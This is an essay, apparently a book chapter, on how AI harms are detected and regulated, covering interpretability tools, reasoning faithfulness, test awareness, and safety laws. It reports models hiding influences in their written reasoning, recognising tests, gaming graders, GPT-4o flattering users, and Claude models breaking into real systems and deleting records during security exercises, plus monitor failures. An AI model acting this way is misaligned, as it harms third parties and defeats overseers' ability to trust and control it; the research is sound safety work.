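*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes what may be the most useful advance of 2026, a method that doesn't require tracing every step of a model's computation. Researchers at Anthropic trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary English, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the relevant information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and the agents that could read these descriptions did better than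 those using other methods.

Durán and Jongsma's objection fully applies here, because one opaque system is explaining another. The reconstruction test only partly answers it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and can vary with the layer of the network that researchers examine. It recommends confirming the descriptions by other means before treating them as findings. The method is better suited to helping investigators decide where to look than to certifying that a model is safe.

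### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Reading this text is much easier than other ways of trying to understand a model, but it can mislead, because a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

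The team then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time. These are old models, and they could have answered many of the questions without writing out any reasoning, so the figures may understate how much written reasoning reveals on harder tasks.

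A simple calculation shows what such rates mean for someone who reads the reasoning. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers depend on something improper, and that the model admits this a quarter of the time and never admits it falsely. Among the answers with no admission, the improper share is

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7 per cent.

The reader has caught a quarter of the bad answers, which is useful, but has only slightly more reason to trust the rest.

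A July 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning is valuable despite its gaps. On some difficult tasks, a model has to write down intermediate steps because it can't hold them all internally. On easier tasks, it may write them without needing to, and could stop doing so. *The AI Black Box*, an article from Massachusetts General Hospital, draws the same distinction for medicine. A model may need written steps to work through a complicated case, but not to recognise an obvious abnormality on an X-ray.

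Korbak and colleagues said that the opportunity to monitor AI models by reading their reasoning is fragile, because future models might reason in a form that people can't read, and some kinds of training might make the written reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. Developers who follow this advice might have to give up a faster or cheaper model for one whose reasoning is easier to read.

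The descriptions of internal activity from 2026 let researchers compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, according to these descriptions, Claude registered that it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. Claude often didn't mention this in its answers. The method makes mistakes, but the difference is large. It weakens the case for trusting an agent because of its test results, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards if the model can tell the test from real work.

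### Evidence that would settle the question

For a narrow diagnostic tool, the decisive evidence is a trial on new patients at several hospitals, with results broken down by patient group and an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. A hospital has good reason to use an opaque tool for the tested task if it clearly beats both the doctors and the best readable model, but little reason if a readable model does equally well.

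Decisions that people are entitled to contest, such as bail and credit, need more than evidence of accuracy. A lender could show that its model is right 99 per cent of the time, but an applicant in the other 1 per cent would still need to know what to dispute. The comparison that Rudin wants sellers to publish would show how much accuracy, if any, society loses by requiring reasons. When people can check the answer itself, as with a formal proof, they need evidence only about the checker and the statement it checked.

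General-purpose agents are the hardest case, but Sharkey and colleagues' definition suggests a test. Researchers who understand an agent should be able to predict what it will do in situations new to both them and the agent. Independent teams could plant hidden faults in some models as large as commercial ones, mix these with sound models, and see whether investigators can tell which are which. Amodei describes an early exercise of this kind in which colleagues deliberately introduced a fault and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. A convincing result would require investigators to find nearly all the faults, including kinds they had not practised on, with few false alarms. They would also have to find faults that arise on their own in training, which may be harder to detect than planted ones. Until someone achieves this, the case for relying on an agent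 depends on how well people limit what it can do when it goes wrong.

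## Can harmful effects be found in time?

Limiting what an agent can do helps only if somebody notices harm while the limits still hold. OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update four days after its release began, but American hospitals relied on a weak alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for about three years before outside researchers published how many cases it missed. Companies, governments and researchers look for harmful effects at every stage of a system's life, starting before anyone has built it.

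### Impact assessment and the limits of foresight

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could affect, how it could harm them and what would reduce the harm. The developer, or the organisation that plans to use the system, usually writes it before building or buying anything. An assessment costs little and can expose a badly chosen goal before anyone depends on the system. An assessor who asked what the hospital algorithm was predicting could have found its fault without running it, since researchers already knew that the health system spent less on Black patients.

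An assessment can't cover effects that nobody imagines. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review of a ChatGPT update, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The people who write an assessment also often want the project to go ahead, so they have a reason to list fewer harms.

Scored forecasts give some idea of how well experts can predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on the four that measured AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical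 Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

Four questions are a small sample, and unlikely things sometimes happen, but all four surprises were in the same direction. General caution about technology doesn't explain them, because the same people expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, although the group's median was much more accurate than its typical member. Anyone planning for AI therefore has good reason to pool forecasts and take trends seriously. The results don't help in deciding whom to trust about catastrophe, because accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

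These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and its effects on society are probably harder to predict. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups almost agreed, at 20.5 and 18 per cent.

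The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extreme social effects, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every such event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they supposed a tenfold acceleration. The sample was only eighteen people, and nobody can score their answers yet. But these results suggest that better measurements of ability could settle disputes about speed and still leave experts divided over the consequences, which are what an impact assessment has to predict.

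### What a clean test result is worth

Developers test a model after building it, often with help from contractors and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Ordinary tests give the model a fixed set of tasks and measure how often it fails. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make it fail, for instance by disguising a forbidden request. Success shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in normal use. Red teams may also find nothing simply because they lacked time or ingenuity.

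Rare failures can easily escape ordinary tests. The formula used for the diagnostic tool, 3/n, puts the highest plausible failure rate after 10,000 clean tests at 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that allows

1,000,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300,000 failures a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But suppose the system really does fail once in 100,000 uses. The chance that n tests catch a failure with rate p at least once is

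1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for 10,000 tests comes to about 10 per cent. The developer would probably see a perfect score, and users would then meet the failure about 10,000 times on the first day. To push the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion clean tests.

All of this assumes that each test is a random sample of future use, which is seldom true. Testers write tasks they can think of and know how to score. Suppose that 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind the testers never considered, such as very long conversations with someone who is unwell, and that the system fails in a tenth of those. It would then fail a million times a day. Extra tests drawn from the other 99 per cent of uses would not reveal these failures, so the developer needs different kinds of tests more than it needs a larger number of them.

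### Models that recognise a test

Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each record to see whether they could tell which kind it was. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google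 scored higher than that company's older ones.

The scores are approximate because about 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings came from the style of whichever AI system had written the real conversations, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. They also measured whether models can spot a test when asked. A model with this ability might not consider whether it is being tested while it works, or might notice a test and behave no differently.

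Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Microsoft researchers identified internal activity that accompanied test awareness in several open models, then strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises results on both sides. In one experiment, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open-weight models in 2026 and found small effects at most. These two experiments covered only what models wrote, so they provide little evidence about awareness that a model doesn't express.

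Even the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test can make test results hard to use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Suppose that a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 2,000 then count as evidence, and the number of failures a day that the tests cannot rule out rises from 300,000 to 1.5 million.

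*Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators standard access, and strengthening safeguards after release. Strengthening safeguards seems the safest choice because it helps even if nobody finds a way to disguise tests from models.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it treats its actions in a simulated world as having no consequences. This became a practical problem in 2026.

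### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which Claude models got into the computers of real organisations. All four happened during exercises, built by an outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another model mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name and deleted some of the real company's records.

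Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported three cases it had found among roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

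Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run an exercise that the model couldn't solve within the permitted limits and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since added one, and says other gaps probably remain.

The models' own explanations were a poor guide to what had gone wrong. They often wrote that they were in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with increasingly clear evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness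 and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

This also affects how companies monitor their models. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records, a kind that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Another kind that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

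The rate of seven runs in 481 million transcripts is misleadingly low, since few of those transcripts combined an order to attack with an open internet connection. When Anthropic recreated parts of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. It is unclear how far these figures apply outside a simulation. In Anthropic's defence, proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Still, the many clean runs in a sealed environment had not shown what would happen if the isolation failed.

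### Staged release and the ChatGPT update

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users first and compares their experience with everyone else's before releasing it more widely. This exposes the model to tasks that testers didn't think of. It works best for problems that are common and show up quickly. A trial with 10,000 users would probably miss a fault that harms one in 100,000, just as 10,000 tests would. Even if the trial included someone affected, the company might not notice the harm.

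A small trial missed a common fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

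The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
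- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because the model was judged partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to make it sycophantic. A more flattering model was therefore likely to do well.

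The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all of ChatGPT's users on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and started restoring the old version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. Defenders of learning through use can point to how quickly the company discovered and reversed its mistake. Collingridge would have approved of a decision so easy to undo. But OpenAI found the problem only after the full release, because the staged release had failed to reveal it. Flattery is also easy to notice, whereas a change that made people slightly more dependent on the program over several months could have passed the same checks without anyone complaining.

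OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. The promise is probably more valuable than the tests, because the next fault may also be one nobody has thought to measure.

### Studies of systems in use

Companies can study millions of conversations for signs of harm, and they alone hold most of those records. The records show what people ask and how the system answers, but usually not what happens to the people afterwards. They also don't establish causes. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. A trial that randomly assigns people to different kinds of use can distinguish between these explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, links to such a trial, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media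 Lab on chatbots' psychological and social effects.

Hospitals are better placed than chatbot companies to find harmful effects, because they record what happens to their patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, released a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study comparing the program's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over about ten months in 2018 and 2019.

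Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. The program sent alerts for 18 per cent of patients, and roughly seven in eight alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 83 per cent in the developer's figures. Doctors also already knew about many of the cases it caught. Only about 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis were identified by the program and missed by a clinician, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

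Epic had tested enough patients, using data from 405,000 encounters, but it had defined sepsis differently from the researchers. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients. The program also used antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the program's alerts partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

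This first version used a form of logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors in a way engineers can read. Like COMPAS, it was opaque mostly because of commercial secrecy.

Epic released a more complex second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It performed better than the original at all four, ranking pairs of patients correctly between 82 and 92 per cent of the time. False alarms remained a problem. When the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct, depending on the health system. The score needed to trigger the alarm at that setting ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm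 its staff with alerts.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the program on its own patients. This is sensible, but small hospitals would have to do work that even large ones often skip. A program can also stay in use after a fault is found. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### What incident databases count

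Incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. Journalists, volunteers and researchers do most of the collecting, although some laws now require developers to report the most serious cases. The databases are good at showing that a kind of failure exists but much worse at showing how common it is.

The AI Incident Database, which people compile mainly from news stories, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, reaching number 1,618. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for the yearly totals of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists far more events. Its total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December, an increase of more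 than 30 a day, compared with fewer than two a day for the AI Incident Database between May and July.

The totals differ so much because the two count different things. The OECD's automated monitor searches the news and includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. On 2 December these included an interview in which Elon Musk warned about human extinction and a talk to students by the Greek prime minister about fake videos. The monitor's total can therefore rise in a week when more politicians voice worries about AI, even if AI causes no more harm.

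Human editors avoid that error but introduce others. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and then searched for older ones. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries in the latest batch came from Kosovo, which reflects his research more than the danger of AI there. The batch also includes events from as early as 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years change as editors add old events.

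Each incident also counts as one entry, whatever its scale. The latest batch includes one entry about a fraudster who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money from a couple in Florida, and another about an earthquake warning system that reportedly failed to send urgent alerts to millions of people in 2023.

Atherton told Time that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed, and that growing media attention explains part of the rise. Reporters can't write about harm that nobody has connected to AI, such as a case of sepsis that the program missed. The counts also don't adjust for how much people used AI. If use doubled while incidents rose by half, AI would have become safer per use even though the count went up.

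MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify incidents because there are now too many for people to read them all carefully. Classification makes the records easier to search, but it can't reveal incidents that nobody reported.

### Access for outside researchers

Independent researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicise. Their findings depend heavily on what they are allowed to see. Anyone can test a public model by using it, and customers' records were enough to expose the faults of the sepsis program and the hospital algorithm. But misbehaviour inside a laboratory doesn't show up in customers' records, so investigators need the company's own records to find it.

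Access to a company's documents alone has limited value, because reviewers can only judge whether the company's argument makes sense and can't discover that it left something out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

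METR has had closer access when investigating incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, two of its staff and a contractor from another research group studied OpenAI's agents and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. For its own four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR a wide range of transcripts and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. The arrangement helped before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR.

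Outside testing has its own dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Testers who switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do need isolation and monitoring at least as good as the developer's.

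METR's investigations of these incidents also began after the models had reached real systems. That is early enough when the victims can restore their records and the company can repair its tests. If the harm were irreversible, outsiders would have to watch the tests as they ran and have the authority to stop them.

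## Which safeguards experts recommend and which are required

METR's investigators could study the break-ins of 2026 because the companies gave them access. Many experts think outside investigators should not need a company's permission. Several research teams have asked specialists which safeguards would help most, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since made some of these compulsory, mostly those that involve documentation and reporting.

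### Surveys that rank safeguards

The oldest of these surveys, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society whether laboratories should follow each of 50 practices, and 51 of them replied. A majority agreed with 49 of the practices. Support reached 98 per cent for several, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous abilities, and outside audits. Respondents disagreed with a practice in only 4.5 per cent of their answers, so the survey is a poor guide to which practices should come first.

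The survey is more useful for the practices that respondents disputed. About 16 per cent disagreed that laboratories should avoid sudden jumps in ability, 15 per cent that they should let other laboratories scrutinise their models, and 14 per cent that they should treat an update like a new model. Two years later, an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, which supports the majority's view on updates.

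*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey completed by 76 of the 303 experts approached in August 2024. Each expert judged whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as power and communications; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias. The experts then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. The paper gives priority to eight measures.

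| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce risk (lowest and highest of the four risks) | Put it among their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of a model before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 54% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 53% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 49% |
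| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 45% |
| Outside review of how a company runs its tests | 63–83% | 45% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% | 42% |

Support for some measures depended on the kind of harm. About 72 per cent thought that restricting what a released model can do, for example by denying it web access, would help protect critical sectors, but only 33 per cent thought it would reduce bias. This difference makes sense because an agent needs an internet connection to attack a power company, while a biased credit score can harm people without one.

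Only about 37 per cent of respondents thought that critical sectors would be safer if developers changed the model itself, either by training it to be harmless or by using "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge. Several experts doubted that unlearning is reliable, since users may be able to recover the removed knowledge. Respondents preferred arrangements that allow scrutiny from outside the company, which is reasonable when nobody can read a model's weights to confirm that a repair has worked.

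The percentages are probably too optimistic. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies implemented it well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. Several participants objected that these were large assumptions. Only six of the 76 participants worked in industry, so few had first-hand knowledge of what the measures would cost or how companies might evade them. The researchers also warn that an expert who thinks a measure would work may still oppose adopting it.

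### How much risk experts expect to remain

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much danger would remain if governments and companies took sensible precautions, which neither survey did. They consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

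The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add new precautions, then assuming that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

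Without new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigation, five stayed above 10 per cent:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks (12 per cent, down from 21.5)
- weapons and cyberattacks that people carry out with AI (12 per cent, down from 21)
- environmental harm (12 per cent)
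- concentration of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits (11 per cent, down from 18)
- inequality and unemployment (11 per cent)

All the others stayed at 5 per cent or more.

These figures are not comparable with the estimates of human extinction in other surveys. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here, so Amodei's botnet would qualify even if it killed nobody. Nor did the study estimate the chance that at least one of the five catastrophes happens. If they always happened together, that chance would be 12 per cent. If they were independent, it would be

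1 − 0.88³ × 0.89² ≈ 46 per cent.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the categories overlap. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two categories.

The experts put the chance of competition between developers leading to catastrophe at about 17 per cent without new precautions and 7 per cent with them, which is surprisingly hopeful. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If he is right, cutting it by more than half would be a great achievement, and pragmatic efforts hardly seem enough to do it. Companies had promised a good deal by the end of 2026 but had not agreed on any limit to their pace.

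Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a strict licensing system. They did not ask which mitigations work. Participants may also be more worried than other experts, because people who specialise in a danger tend to rate it highly, and of the invited experts whose replies the team could track, only a fifth took part. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is therefore good evidence that specialists don't expect ordinary precautions to be enough, but we can learn very little from it about what any particular law would achieve.

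### Agreement and division across the surveys

Experts very strongly supported outside audits and risk assessment before release in both 2023 and 2024, and broadly supported incident reporting and whistleblower protection in 2024. The Delphi participants assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, though they did not rank safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of answers, and the inference is fair because users and the public were the most exposed to the risks and can do the least about them.

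The surveys are less independent than they look. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both the 2023 and the 2024 study, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Both teams chose whom to invite, mostly people who already worked on AI risk.

Experts largely agree on safeguards that produce information, but they are much more divided over what anyone should be forced to do with it and over measures that would restrain development. In 2023 they disagreed most often about avoiding jumps in ability. In 2024 only 18 per cent included registering large training runs with a government among their ten measures, although a government that wanted to control the pace of development would need to know about those runs. More of them, 45 per cent, chose a halt at a limit set by a third party, but that was still far fewer than chose audits.

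### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the binding laws. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

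The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Tech Jack Solutions noted in May that negotiators had kept this date when they postponed others. The office can now seek a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also accept deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary,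 and Meta refused when the code came out. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can argue that it has done so without an outside evaluator.

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

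The postponement matters for opaque systems because the high-risk rules include the requirement for human oversight. Job applicants rejected by an opaque program will have to wait another year for that protection. The amendments also add new prohibitions, give the AI Office a larger enforcement role, and widen permission to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Detecting bias can require such data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the hospital algorithm only because they knew which patients were Black.

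### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first such law in the nation and describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the unofficial full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

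These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Reporting on internal models matters because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face.

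Under SB 53, a company still writes its own rules, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they were involved in assessing each model, but it could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved at all. It can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company's promises are therefore legally binding only until the company changes them. This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary framework, because breaking a promise is now illegal and any change has to be made public.

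The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The fine alone deters a company only if the fine times the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If that chance is even, the maximum fine deters only violations that gain the company less than $500,000. The smallest company subject to these duties takes in that much about every nine hours. Bad publicity may matter more to such companies than the fine.

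The reporting rule also has a high threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Besides cases in which someone dies or is injured, the term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of harm on that scale.

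The Hugging Face break-in did little damage and, as far as anyone has reported, hurt nobody. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that tried to hack the program grading them were deceiving their developer in the sense SB 53 intends. If they weren't, OpenAI had no duty under that law to report a major AI incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents publicly anyway, but a reporting law is meant to make companies disclose incidents they would rather keep private.

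### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force and, according to Davis Polk, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The text from the New York State Senate copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophe, but differs in several ways that affect enforcement.

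New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that Hochul had proposed allowing 15 days, as California does, and requiring reports only of confirmed incidents, before legislative leaders won the stricter rule. The difference could be important for opaque systems, because engineers may know within hours that a model has done something alarming but need weeks to work out why. Under New York's rule, they can't wait for the explanation before they report.

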